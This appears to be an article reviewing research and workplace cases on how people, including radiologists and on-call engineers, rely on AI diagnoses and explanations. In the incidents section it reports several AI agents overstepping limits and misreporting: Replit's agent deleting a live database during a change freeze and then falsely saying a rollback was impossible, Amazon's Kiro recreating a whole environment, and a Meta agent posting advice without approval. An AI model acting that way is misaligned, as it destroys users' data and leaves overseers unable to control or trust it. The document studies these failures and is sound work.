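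Radiologists also followed wrong diagnoses in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The 101 American radiologists had 13.6 years of experience on average and assessed 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each.

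The radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, by 12.2 points over those working alone and 7.2 points over those who saw the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses don't show this very clearly. Radiologists followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with reasoning and between 25% and 31% of those without it. Part of the advantage came from the model itself, which was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it did not (75%). When the researchers kept only the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage, although another analysis that adjusted for correctness still favoured it.

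So the reasoning seems to have helped these experts without making them more gullible, a better result than the lay participants had with moles. The ranked list did worse. Radiologists gave its first diagnosis in 63% to 80% of the cases where that diagnosis was wrong. This is surprising, because a list of alternatives should in principle discourage people from settling on one too early. But the formats were wrong on different cases, seven of the 20 for the list's first diagnosis and four for the step-by-step diagnosis, so a few unusually tempting errors could explain much of the gap.

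Explanations also helped dermatologists a little. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with plain AI support and 82.7% with explanations added, though only 34 of them improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations also raised dermatologists' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses. Greater trust is useful only if the system is reliable. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report both higher accuracy and false reliance among physicians.

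An AI's estimate can sway experts even when it comes without an explanation. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts were more accurate overall with the AI, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate. This is lower than most figures for how often people follow a wrong AI diagnosis, partly because it leaves out cases where the expert would have been wrong anyway.

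In their final estimates, the experts gave the AI's number nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. A time limit increased that weight. Harmful changes did not become more frequent under the limit, but the resulting errors were larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues did not vary explanations, so their experiment cannot show whether a good argument would have strengthened or weakened the AI's influence. Time pressure probably makes it harder for an explanation to help, because the reader needs time to finish it and think about it. The step-by-step explanations in the radiology experiment averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the plain diagnoses.

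Expertise therefore reduces the harm, at least in people who know the particular kind of problem well, but doesn't remove it. A job title is a poor measure of such expertise. The primary care physicians in the skin experiment were professionals, but they were nearly always wrong about those photographs without help.

### Lasting effects of a wrong explanation

Wrong explanations can do harm even when the answer is right. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues had 160 people identify the architectural styles of buildings. Some worked without AI, while the others received AI advice with no explanation, a correct explanation or an incorrect one. The participants then classified buildings without help.

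People who had seen correct advice with incorrect explanations did worse at the task than people who had not been misled, both while the AI was helping them and afterwards. They had learned wrong rules from the AI, and their descriptions of how to tell the styles apart contained flawed reasoning.

This matters for the many AI diagnoses that name the right component but get the mechanism wrong, as happened with the Volvo trucks. If the repair works, nobody has a reason to question the explanation. For example, an AI might blame heavy traffic for a crash that a memory leak caused. Restarting the service clears the leaked memory, so the explanation seems right, and the engineer will look at traffic first next time. Colleagues can pick up the mistake from written reports, and so could assistants such as ARGUS that look up similar past incidents.

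The experiment used beginners and a task with clear visual rules, so the effect would probably be smaller for an engineer who has run the same system for years. New staff are more like the participants, and they are also the most likely to use an assistant's explanations to learn the job.

### Why causal stories about failures are hard to check

None of these experiments involved a running system that had failed, but they suggest where explanations of such failures will help. Ziadeh and Knoche distinguish diagnostic tasks, in which the data includes nearly everything relevant, from what they call inferential tasks, in which people must explain something that has happened without access to crucial variables. Their example is a hospital whose patients' outcomes have worsened for reasons its records may not contain. Explaining most outages is an inferential task in this sense, even though engineers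 call it diagnosis.

Someone solving an LSAT question can check the argument against the passage, but an operator can check a causal explanation only against the telemetry that someone chose to collect and the assistant retrieved. In the case of the deleted software image, an operator who opened every source that ARGUS cited would have found nothing wrong.

Operators may also lack the knowledge they need to catch a wrong explanation. To reject the checkout diagnosis, the operator has to know that the account service uses the same database and has had no recent release. An engineer who built the shop would know this and might think of it immediately. Someone on call for forty services, most of them written by other teams, may not know it, and for that failure is closer to the lay participants than to the radiologists. Companies often give junior staff the first look at an alert, so the explanation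 may reach the person least able to test it.

An explanation can even make it easier to check the wrong evidence. An operator needs only a minute to open all the evidence cited in the checkout report, and because all of it is accurate, the operator becomes more certain of a wrong diagnosis. The evidence that would refute the diagnosis is in a graph that the report doesn't mention, and finding that graph takes as much work as it would have without the assistant.

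Some diagnoses are easy to check. If a report blames a release for errors that began before it went out, an operator can reject the report by comparing two timestamps. A claim that a server ran out of memory is also easy to test if the system recorded memory use. For diagnoses like these, a specific explanation with links to its evidence should help operators catch mistakes, and even an engineer new to the system could use it.

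A short report may also omit the kind of inconsistency that made people more cautious in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In the Redis case, an operator would have had to read the transcript to see the inconsistency.

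## What has happened when engineers relied on AI diagnoses at work?

Engineers who use AI diagnoses at work mostly treat them as a good place to start looking, and are warier of the repairs the AI suggests. News reports describe a few incidents in which people acted on false information from an AI, but most involved bad advice, and in none did someone clearly follow a wrong diagnosis. The evidence consists of small interview studies, engineers' own accounts and incidents that companies describe only briefly. Nobody seems to have measured how often operators at work accept a wrong diagnosis.

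### What six engineers thought of ARGUS

The fullest study is of ARGUS, the assistant that posts diagnoses of Kubernetes failures in a chat channel. Besides running the ten trials with introduced faults, Senja and colleagues interviewed six engineers at the company where they built ARGUS. One engineer handled about thirty incidents a month, another about twelve, and the other four fewer than five each. The researchers showed the engineers reports from the trials and asked how useful and clear the reports were. Some of the engineers had also seen ARGUS work on real incidents.

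All six engineers used the diagnosis to form their first idea of the cause, but they all doubted the recommended fixes. One said of a report without fixes, "I would fully trust it". The engineers wanted ARGUS to keep its read-only access until it had a long record of correct output, and none proposed letting it act entirely on its own.

The engineers' attitude matches the trials, in which ARGUS got the cause at least partly right every time but proposed some useless fixes. It doesn't show that they could recognise a wrong diagnosis, because ARGUS never gave a clearly wrong one in the trials. The AutoCAMS students also had good reason to trust their aid until it gave a wrong diagnosis, which many of them then followed. The engineers may also have been more positive because the tool came from their own organisation, as Senja and colleagues acknowledge.

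The engineers estimated that ARGUS saved them 20 to 30 minutes on failures in an unfamiliar messaging system, but only two to five minutes on routine ones. With ARGUS, an engineer who had joined three months earlier could understand a fault in a subsystem they had never worked with, while a senior engineer who recognised an alert from memory gained little. The tool therefore saves the most time for the people least able to judge its diagnosis. Another engineer could decide whether an out-of-hours alert needed escalating without opening a laptop, but would have no chance of noticing a wrong diagnosis without looking at the system.

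Even careful readers can approve a report that an experienced engineer would not act on. The two raters who marked the ARGUS reports used criteria that the researchers had set in advance. They had no outage to deal with, and they could compare each diagnosis with the fault that the researchers had introduced. They agreed on 25 of the 30 marks. The on-call engineer who settled the five disagreements also lowered four marks that both raters had set at the maximum. (The paper's text gives four, though its table of results marks five.)

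One report included a step to inspect the connection to Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, although nothing in the evidence involved Vault. Another named the failing program but missed a configuration file that the program depended on, and its suggested commands would not run until someone had checked that file. Both raters had also missed the command that searched the wrong company's image registry. Most of these faults were in the suggested fixes, which supports the engineers' doubts. They also show that people who know the right answer can still miss errors in a well-written report.

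### A confidence label that measured the evidence

ARGUS's confidence label reflects how many of its queries succeeded and how many of three kinds of background material it found: written diagnostic procedures, similar past incidents and notes about a particular subsystem. The top label is "Very High". A report can get the next label, "High", even if some queries failed, as long as at least 60% succeeded and ARGUS found at least one kind of background material. Worse results lead to "Medium", "Low" or "Very Low".

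Applying these rules to the published counts gives seven reports labelled "Very High" and three labelled "High". Their marks were as follows.

| Label | Reports | Cause fully right | Evidence fully adequate | Fixes fully usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| High | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The label worked roughly as its designers intended, since the "High" reports more often had gaps in their evidence. But it did not reliably indicate whether the cause or the fixes were right. Both reports with a partly right cause had the top label, as did all three with faulty fixes. This shows that the label can mislead, but ten reports are too few to show that it usually does.

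A diagnosis can be right even when some queries fail. In one "High" case, four queries about an unresponsive machine failed because ARGUS lacked permission to make them, but it found the cause from other records.

Two of the engineers found the label useful as a sign of missing data, while three either ignored it under stress or thought it harmful. One of the three, with experience in high-stakes operations, warned that showing high confidence too early could "guide the team into the wrong direction". Senja and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what the engineers wanted to know. The label describes the quality of the evidence, but the engineers who dismissed it wanted to know whether the diagnosis was correct.

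Several engineers proposed letting gaps in the evidence lower the label but letting nothing raise it beyond what the evidence supports. This would help only with gaps that ARGUS can detect. In the real incident with the deleted software image, ARGUS couldn't query Amazon's image store, so no query failed and the success rate didn't change. When the system refuses a query, the report lists the failure in a section on coverage, but the reader has to click to open it.

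Four of the six engineers described cases where ARGUS fell short, each time because it could not reach the data it needed. Their most common request was access to Amazon's systems. An incomplete diagnosis could still help someone who knew where to look next. One engineer read that an image was missing, skipped the usual Kubernetes checks and went straight to Amazon's console. A newcomer with the same report might have tried to restart the job.

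### Failed tests at Westermo

Engineers at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment, instead valued the evidence more than the diagnosis. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant the researchers built on GPT-5.4 to investigate Westermo's failed overnight tests. When a device fails a test, staff must work out whether the fault lies in the product, the testing software or the test environment, and the relevant logs may be spread over several devices.

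The researchers built one version with a single AI agent and another with a team of specialised agents. Six Westermo staff, with jobs ranging from software development to project management, read a report from each version on each of two real failures. Their ratings for five of the six qualities, including correctness and trust, ranged from the lowest possible score to the highest. The staff found the single agent's report more useful for one failure and the team's report more useful for the other.

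In a group discussion, the staff said the quoted log entries were one of the most valuable parts, because they gave them a place to start whether or not they accepted the stated cause. ARGUS's users relied more on the diagnosis itself. The setting may explain some of this difference, since someone investigating last night's failed test has more time to read logs than someone handling an outage. Some reports had wrong timestamps, which made the logs hard to find and slowed checking in the cases that most needed it.

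The Westermo staff also worried that a plausible wrong conclusion could still affect where they searched after they had put the report aside. If the agent describes part of a log as normal, one of them said, "then you might not even think about looking there". The laboratory experiments would miss this harm because they count anyone who rejects the aid's diagnosis as having caught the error. An engineer at work could reject the assistant's diagnosis and still fail to examine a component it had described as healthy.

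Each report also included the agent's self-reported confidence, which was uncalibrated. The staff found it hard to interpret but wanted low or medium values shown near the top.

Jansson and colleagues ran both versions 30 times on each failure, 120 runs in all, to compare their speed, cost and consistency. The single agent took about 40 seconds per report and the team about 130, and the single agent cost about half as much. It also reached the same conclusion more often across runs, but it may have just been repeating the same mistake, as the Grafana agent did when it blamed the same searches in 10 of 16 runs.

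The study's main weakness is that nobody independently established what had caused the two failures, so the correctness ratings are impressions. A low rating could mean that someone caught a wrong diagnosis or rejected a right one, and there is no way to tell which.

### Reliability engineers at Anthropic

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon conference in London, Palcuie gives the clearest first-hand account of a recurring wrong diagnosis. He keeps Anthropic's Claude models running, and he now often asks Claude about an incident before he opens his own graphs. He calls it superhuman at gathering evidence but does not trust it to interpret what it finds.

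Palcuie's example is a fault in a cache. When someone sends Claude a prompt, the servers process it once and save the intermediate results so they don't have to reprocess the whole text for every word of the answer. If this cache breaks, the servers suddenly have to process many prompts again. On his graphs, the number of requests roughly doubles when the errors begin, and later both fall together.

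Every time Palcuie showed Claude such a graph, it answered that demand had risen and that the company needed more servers. The increase was real, but the broken cache had caused it. Palcuie had corrected Claude six or seven times. He says that a note in its standing instructions fixes this one fault, but that Claude will still confuse correlation with cause in other situations.

Palcuie rejects the diagnosis because he has seen the same outage many times. He expects that it would immediately persuade a new team member. This is a prediction, not an observed case, but it fits the experiments in which people who knew little about a subject gave wrong explanations the most weight. The recommended extra servers might even appear to fix the problem, because they could absorb some of the repeated processing while the cache stayed broken.

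Palcuie also describes a diagnosis that he was right to believe. On New Year's Eve, one of the models began returning server errors. Claude traced them to the image-handling code and found that each failing request it examined contained exactly 22 images. It then found about 200 accounts that had begun sending such requests that night. They belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same period, at about nine a minute, and most of the others had never sent a request. Claude concluded that this was fraud and that the server errors were a side effect. Palcuie says that on his own he would have filed a software bug for another team and not called the people who deal with account abuse.

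An operator who dismissed every surprising AI diagnosis would have missed the fraud. The fraud diagnosis was easier to test than the cache diagnosis. Each step towards it was a count that an engineer could repeat with a single query, and 200 accounts were unlikely to have all sent 22 images by coincidence. The counts for the cache were just as accurate, but they fitted two explanations with cause and effect reversed.

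Sachin Malhotra, an engineer on another Anthropic team, has had better results. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, Malhotra describes using Claude as the first responder when the company's automated system for testing and releasing code fails. One evening, about 44 tests had stopped running. Claude found that they had disappeared when someone switched on a setting that morning, and that switching it off would be safe. Malhotra asked a colleague to do so. Three minutes later, Claude confirmed that the rules for skipping tests were gone and the error rate was back to normal.

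The check on the skipping rules is stronger evidence than the check on the error rate because it tests the proposed mechanism, whereas an error rate can recover by coincidence. Switching a setting off is also quick and easy to undo, so acting on a wrong diagnosis would have done little harm. Adding servers, as Claude suggested to Palcuie, would have taken longer to test and might have given a misleading result.

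Malhotra's article promotes a product and gives figures for speed but not accuracy. Half of Claude's first analyses appear within 14 minutes of the start of an incident, and in the fastest cases the first report identifies the cause within four minutes. He writes that Claude "doesn't always get it right the first time", without saying how often it is wrong. He also describes a mistake of his own, which Claude recorded in its log of lessons: he assumed a cause from a configuration file before looking at the measurements.

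*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) describes a similar division of work at a larger scale, across 156 production incidents at services that run AI models. Automated systems detected about 74% of the incidents before customers reported them. AI tools helped engineers sort the incidents and reduced manual work, but most cases still needed human decisions. The incidents date from April to June 2025, and the models behind such tools have improved a great deal since.

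### Wrong advice at Meta and Amazon

The best-known incidents at large companies involve AI advice or actions rather than diagnoses. Each requires a different kind of prevention. An operator can check a diagnosis against telemetry and reject bad advice, but can stop an agent's harmful action only with limits set beforehand.

In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. According to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, a software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse the question. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. A second employee followed the advice, which made sensitive company and user data accessible to employees who had no right to see it.

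The exposure lasted about two hours. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Meta confirmed the incident but said nobody had mishandled user data. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the company found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

The data was exposed when a person acted on the agent's answer, not when the agent posted it, although headlines focused on the "rogue" agent. Requiring the engineer to approve each post would have helped only if the engineer had noticed that the advice was wrong. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company and so has an interest in the matter, told ITPro that the agent needed no special access: "It just needed a human to trust its output". Meta has not published its incident report, so outsiders cannot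 tell whether the bad advice began with a wrong diagnosis.

In the same month, the Financial Times linked a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site to AI tools. Amazon replied publicly that only one of the recent incidents had involved such tools, and that an engineer in that case had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon also said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI, and it has since updated its internal guidance.

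Other reports about internal documents are harder to reconcile with this. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises reporting by the Financial Times and CNBC. Amazon's site had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. The Financial Times saw a document that named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents over several months, and a later version without that phrase. CNBC reported that a senior executive had promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

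Neither side disputes that an engineer followed wrong advice from an AI tool, but Amazon maintains that the cause was "unrelated to AI". It describes the incident as a user error that its systems allowed to spread too far. Both descriptions could be accurate. If the outage required several conditions, Amazon can emphasise the missing safeguard and another investigator can emphasise the advice. Allspaw objects to the idea of a single root cause for this reason. Here, the choice of cause affects whether people count the incident as a failure of AI.

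The advice also shows that checking an assistant's sources can miss an error. The wiki page was out of date, so an engineer who opened it might have found that it matched what the assistant said. Comparing the page with the current system would have been a better check.

*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes a team whose on-call engineers are supposed to update their written procedures after an incident. The procedures go out of date because nobody enforces this and active problems take priority. The researchers gave the team an AI agent that proposes updates for engineers to review. If it works, AI assistants will have better documentation to draw on, but a mistake that engineers approve could mislead every later investigation that uses the procedure.

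A separate incident at Amazon's cloud business is a clearer example of a wrong action, which can cause damage even when nobody believes a false explanation. Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault* recounts a report that Kiro, an Amazon AI tool, deleted and recreated a whole environment instead of fixing a specific bug. Amazon again blamed user error, because the engineer involved had overly broad permissions, and said the effects were limited to one service in one region of China.

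### The database that Replit's agent said was lost

The public incident closest to a wrong diagnosis happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing an AI agent from Replit, a company whose tools build and run software from plain-language requests. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported from his posts.

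After deleting the database, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data and that it had destroyed every earlier version. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." He had announced the deletion only the day before, so the false statement may have delayed him by less than a day. If he had accepted it as final, he could have lost the data permanently.

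This was a mistake about the extent of the damage, not its cause, but an operator needs to know both. It was also fairly easy to check, since the rollback feature includes "any database changes", according to a description quoted in The Stack. Lemkin later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent instead of relying on its account of what it had deleted.

The agent also said it had deleted the database because it panicked when its queries returned nothing. It wrote this after the event, in reply to Lemkin's questions, though news stories presented it as a confession. The same agent was wrong about the rollback, and evidence on the faithfulness of AI explanations gives little reason to accept such an account without a record of the agent's actions to support it.

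Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He said the company would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separate databases and the planning mode make another deletion less likely, but they would not stop an agent from misinforming a user about whether lost data can be recovered.

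### What incident records leave out

These cases can't show how common such mistakes are, because incidents reach the public only when something goes badly wrong. Public postmortems, the reviews companies write of what happened and why, rarely record the AI hypotheses that engineers discarded. An engineer who loses 20 minutes to a wrong lead before finding the fault will normally write about the fault, and one who rejects a wrong diagnosis straight away has no incident to report. Correct diagnoses are rarely made public either, so the missing cases could make AI assistants look better or worse than they are.

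Information is also lost when companies classify incidents. Someone searching postmortems for AI errors would probably miss one the company had filed under user error. Public databases of AI failures add little when companies publish so little. The AI Incident Database's entry on Meta, *Incident 1471* (2026), contains one news story, which repeats what The Information had already reported.

Companies could learn much more from their own records. ARGUS posts each diagnosis in the incident channel, where it stays alongside what the engineers find later. At Anthropic, whenever a recent incident in the testing and release system had a situation report, Claude wrote the first one. Anyone with access could compare those first reports with the final causes to work out how often the first diagnosis was wrong and how long each wrong one delayed the repair.

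The comparison would be less reliable if the assistant had also decided the final cause, because an error that nobody corrected would count as a success. Anthropic's Claude writes its own account of each resolved incident, including the root cause.

Research on faulty explanations has not filled the gap. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, tested a setting close to industrial control. A simulated controller adjusted generation to follow German electricity demand, and a language model explained each adjustment in one sentence. The researchers falsified the demand readings by 600 megawatts for ten steps. None of the 30 explanations, ten from each of three models, mentioned that anything looked wrong.

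The researchers also gave each model 20 adjustments that went in the wrong direction. Two models justified 16 each, and the third justified 19. Their explanations cited accurate figures but presented the mistakes as sensible caution or as a response to the forecast. All three models are old, and they were asked why the controller had chosen the adjustment, which invited this behaviour by assuming that the controller had a good reason. The falsified readings shifted the controller's estimate by less than 1% of the grid's capacity, so a simple automatic alarm might have missed them as well.

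The experiment measured only the text of the explanations. Raval and colleagues assume that a fluent but wrong explanation would mislead an operator, but they say they did not test this. They suggest that asking even ten people to pick out the explanations based on false readings would be a useful start.

No published experiment seems to have given working on-call engineers a mixture of right and wrong diagnoses from a language model and recorded what they did. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, eight engineers took turns on call during two eight-week phases, and in one phase an AI agent worked on every incident. Researchers could use the same arrangement in a workplace trial to record each diagnosis, the evidence the engineer opened and the first repair they tried, before anyone knew the true cause. Eight weeks might produce few wrong diagnoses, and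 researchers could hardly add false ones to a real outage, but they could add them to a replay of old incidents.

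## Which ways of presenting a diagnosis help operators catch errors?

The most useful designs probably make a wrong diagnosis quick to check or show the operator which diagnoses most need checking. People read evidence far more often when it is already on the screen. Asking people for their own view first has reduced overreliance in some experiments but not others. Stated confidence changes how people rate and use an answer, but experiments have had mixed results on whether it makes people more accurate.

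Most of this evidence comes from lay people answering general questions. No published experiment seems to have tested these designs on operators diagnosing a failure.

| Design | Tests on people | Tests on AI output alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rival hypotheses with evidence for and against | A related display, on medical questions | Data-centre incidents and a simulated chemical plant |
| Links to evidence | General questions and fact-checking | Code audits |
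| Stated uncertainty | General questions, medical questions and fact-checking | None covered here |
| Operator commits to a view first | Several decision tasks | Code audits |
| Second AI as checker | None | Code audits and a simulated chemical plant |

### What a check is worth

Suppose that 15% of an assistant's diagnoses are wrong, that acting on a wrong one wastes 60 minutes, and that a five-minute check catches 80% of errors. An operator who never checks loses an average of 9 minutes per diagnosis. Checking every diagnosis reduces the average to 6.8 minutes, with 5 spent on the check and 1.8 lost to errors it misses.

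Suppose the assistant marks 30% of its diagnoses as doubtful, and 43% of the marked diagnoses are wrong, compared with 3% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 15%. An operator who checks only the marked diagnoses spends 1.5 minutes on checks, loses 1.5 minutes to errors that the checks miss, and loses 1.3 minutes to errors among the unmarked diagnoses, for a total of 4.3 minutes.

| What the operator does | Average cost per diagnosis |
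|---|---|
| Never checks | 9.0 minutes |
| Always checks | 6.8 minutes |
| Checks the 30% that the assistant marks | 4.3 minutes |
| Checks 30% marked at random | 8.3 minutes |
| Always checks, and the check takes 2 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| Always checks, and the check catches only 40% of errors | 10.4 minutes |

A warning helps very little if it doesn't distinguish right diagnoses from wrong ones. Shortening the check from five minutes to two helps slightly more than a good warning does. But checking mostly the wrong evidence is worse than not checking.

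The figures are invented and based on the assumption that all wrong repairs are equally bad. If a repair could destroy data, the operator should check the diagnosis even when it is very likely to be right.

### Rival hypotheses

Most assistants recommend one diagnosis and defend it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes an alternative called Evaluative AI, which presents several plausible explanations with the evidence for and against each, and lets the person choose. For the checkout failure, such a report might list a bad release and an exhausted database as possible causes, with the account service's errors as evidence against the release. The assistant could include those errors only if it had looked for them, but considering the database as well would give it a reason to look.

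Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *JustDiag!*, built an assistant that splits each hypothesis into smaller claims that the telemetry could confirm or refute. Specialised AI agents judge each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided. The assistant then ranks the hypotheses by the number of supporting judgements minus the number of contradicting ones. If it cannot settle on a cause, it can end the case as "stalled" and report its leading hypothesis, the rivals, the conflicts in the evidence and the next check that would help separate them.

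The researchers tested JustDiag and a version of the same assistant without this procedure on 66 real incidents from a large data centre. GPT-5.4 scored each answer against an account written by the centre's engineers. It also scored the process, including how well the assistant used evidence, handled alternatives and disclosed its uncertainty.

| | JustDiag | Same assistant without the procedure |
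|---|---|---|
| Answer score | 57.7 | 51.0 |
| Process score | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Cases marked as resolved | 61 | 65 |
| Average time per case | 7.6 minutes | 5.3 minutes |

The answer score is more informative than the process score, because the process score gives credit for what JustDiag's format makes it write down. It is unclear how much the rival hypotheses contributed. On a subset of ten incidents, removing the competition between hypotheses raised the answer score slightly, from 53.6 to 55.8, while removing the claim-by-claim judgements lowered it to 45.9. Ten incidents are too few to be sure, but testing specific claims may be more valuable than listing more hypotheses.

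JustDiag marked the outcome as uncertain in only four incidents, or 6%, far fewer than the 30% in the calculation. It labelled one provisionally resolved and three stalled. In one stalled case, a surge of connections had coincided with overloaded servers and storage trouble. The simpler assistant attributed the failure to a saturated disk and closed the case. JustDiag's leading diagnosis was an application overwhelmed by connections, but it kept two alternatives open and recommended a further check. That check would give an operator a useful next step, though the researchers did not show the reports to operators.

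*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) used a similar format in a simulated acetone plant. A language model receives the alarms, pump states, trends and a catalogue of possible faults. It returns a ranked list of faults with evidence for and against each, and suggests checks an operator could do to tell them apart. Across 20 scenarios, GPT-5 nano ranked a true fault first in 15, GPT-5 mini in 18, and a simple rule-based method in 14. All three methods ranked a true fault in the top three in every scenario.

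This is a good argument for showing more than one hypothesis. Most of the wrong first choices involved faults with similar early symptoms, such as a restricted gas vent and a faulty pressure sensor, that a further check might tell apart. But the catalogue contained every fault in the test, which made the task easier. Software failures often have causes that nobody has listed in advance. The simulation also had no human operators, so it cannot show whether they would have picked the right fault from the list.

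The radiologists who saw five ranked diagnoses usually gave the first one even when it was wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested a display that shows arguments for and against an answer. In the study, 192 people received eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding whether to accept each answer. One group saw the answer as a map, surrounded by the supporting and opposing arguments, each with an uncertainty score.

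People who saw the map opened links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for people who saw the plain answer. They also searched the web less and were no more accurate (64.6% against 65.7%). One participant saw no need to verify because the tool had summarised all the key information. An operator could likewise assume that a balanced-looking report has already been checked.

The map showed arguments for and against a single answer without comparing it with alternatives, so a list of competing diagnoses might work better. Ending the report with a check that the operator has to make in the live system would probably help too. Seegers and colleagues propose an automatic version for Volvo's trucks. Software would turn each hypothesis into a driving scenario and run it in simulation. The result could count against a hypothesis even if its explanation was persuasive, but the researchers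 have not built this yet.

### Links to evidence

Citations can make an answer more convincing even if nobody reads them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in the answers. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the real citations with random ones from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, though not as much as relevant ones did. Participants checked the citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had them, although they only had to hover over a number to see the web address.

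People look at evidence much more when the interface makes it easy to open. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw an AI's verdicts on eight disputed claims, such as whether a wind turbine can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, they could use the verdict or choose to do more research. They could also open two source documents on the same screen with one click. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

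Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The evidence may well have helped them tell the two apart, but every participant had access to it, so the experiment cannot measure its effect. Choosing "do more research" also had no downside for participants, whereas an operator who does more research prolongs the outage.

Adding a written explanation reduced the share of participants who opened all the documents from 83% to between 55% and 57%. It did not significantly increase the number of wrong verdicts they accepted. Still, operators will probably check a diagnostic report less if it puts a persuasive summary first and the evidence behind a link than if it shows the decisive graph straight away.

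*Log-Insight* (2026) describes an assistant that includes such evidence in every report. The assistant compares the logs of failed and successful requests and copies the figures into the report unchanged. In one example, one server address appears in 15.3% of the error logs and none of the success logs. Engineers can repeat the comparison in the log database before they act. The developers write that engineers at first hesitated to act on AI summaries during outages, and that they adopted the tool mainly because they could verify individual clues. The developers don't report how many wrong diagnoses engineers caught this way.

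A comparison like this can expose an error that a link to the same logs would not. In the checkout failure, comparing failed and successful requests across the whole shop would show that many of the failures were unrelated to the new release.

A link is also useless if it leads to the wrong evidence, as with the assistant that correctly blamed a network rule but cited only the symptoms the rule caused. After their study at Westermo, Jansson and colleagues recommend putting evidence ahead of a definitive diagnosis. They also recommend leaving out detailed reasoning, repeated error descriptions and information about the assistant's internal tools, which staff found unnecessary or confusing.

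### Confidence in words and numbers

The wording of a doubt affects whether people act on it. Villavicencio and colleagues summarise a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, in which people relied less on wrong answers that began with that phrase. The impersonal wording "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

A larger experiment found that showing a chatbot's confidence had only small effects on how people judged its answers. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a drug. Most of the answers carried a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a cautious sentence. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62.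 That difference is small, given that an answer with a 30% chance of being right is probably wrong. Participants were not asked to act on the answers.

Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest one reason for the weak effect. Some read a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the proportion of the answer that was accurate or how closely the answer matched its source. One person thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked. The engineers who used ARGUS also disagreed about what its label meant. A company with good records could avoid some of this confusion by writing "7 in 10 past diagnoses with this label were right", but the effect on what operators do is untested.

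Villavicencio and colleagues also tried showing a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, and colouring each word by how uncertain the model had been when generating it. The coloured words made people agree with the AI more often (73%, up from 67%) without making them more accurate. People who saw the single score reported searching the web somewhat more often for wrong answers (51%) than for right ones (40%), but their accuracy did not improve either. The researchers suggest that the model's scores were overconfident and that the questions were very hard for lay people even with a search engine. Warren and colleagues note that some earlier experiments, with AI systems that predated large language models, did find that a numerical confidence score improved people's performance.

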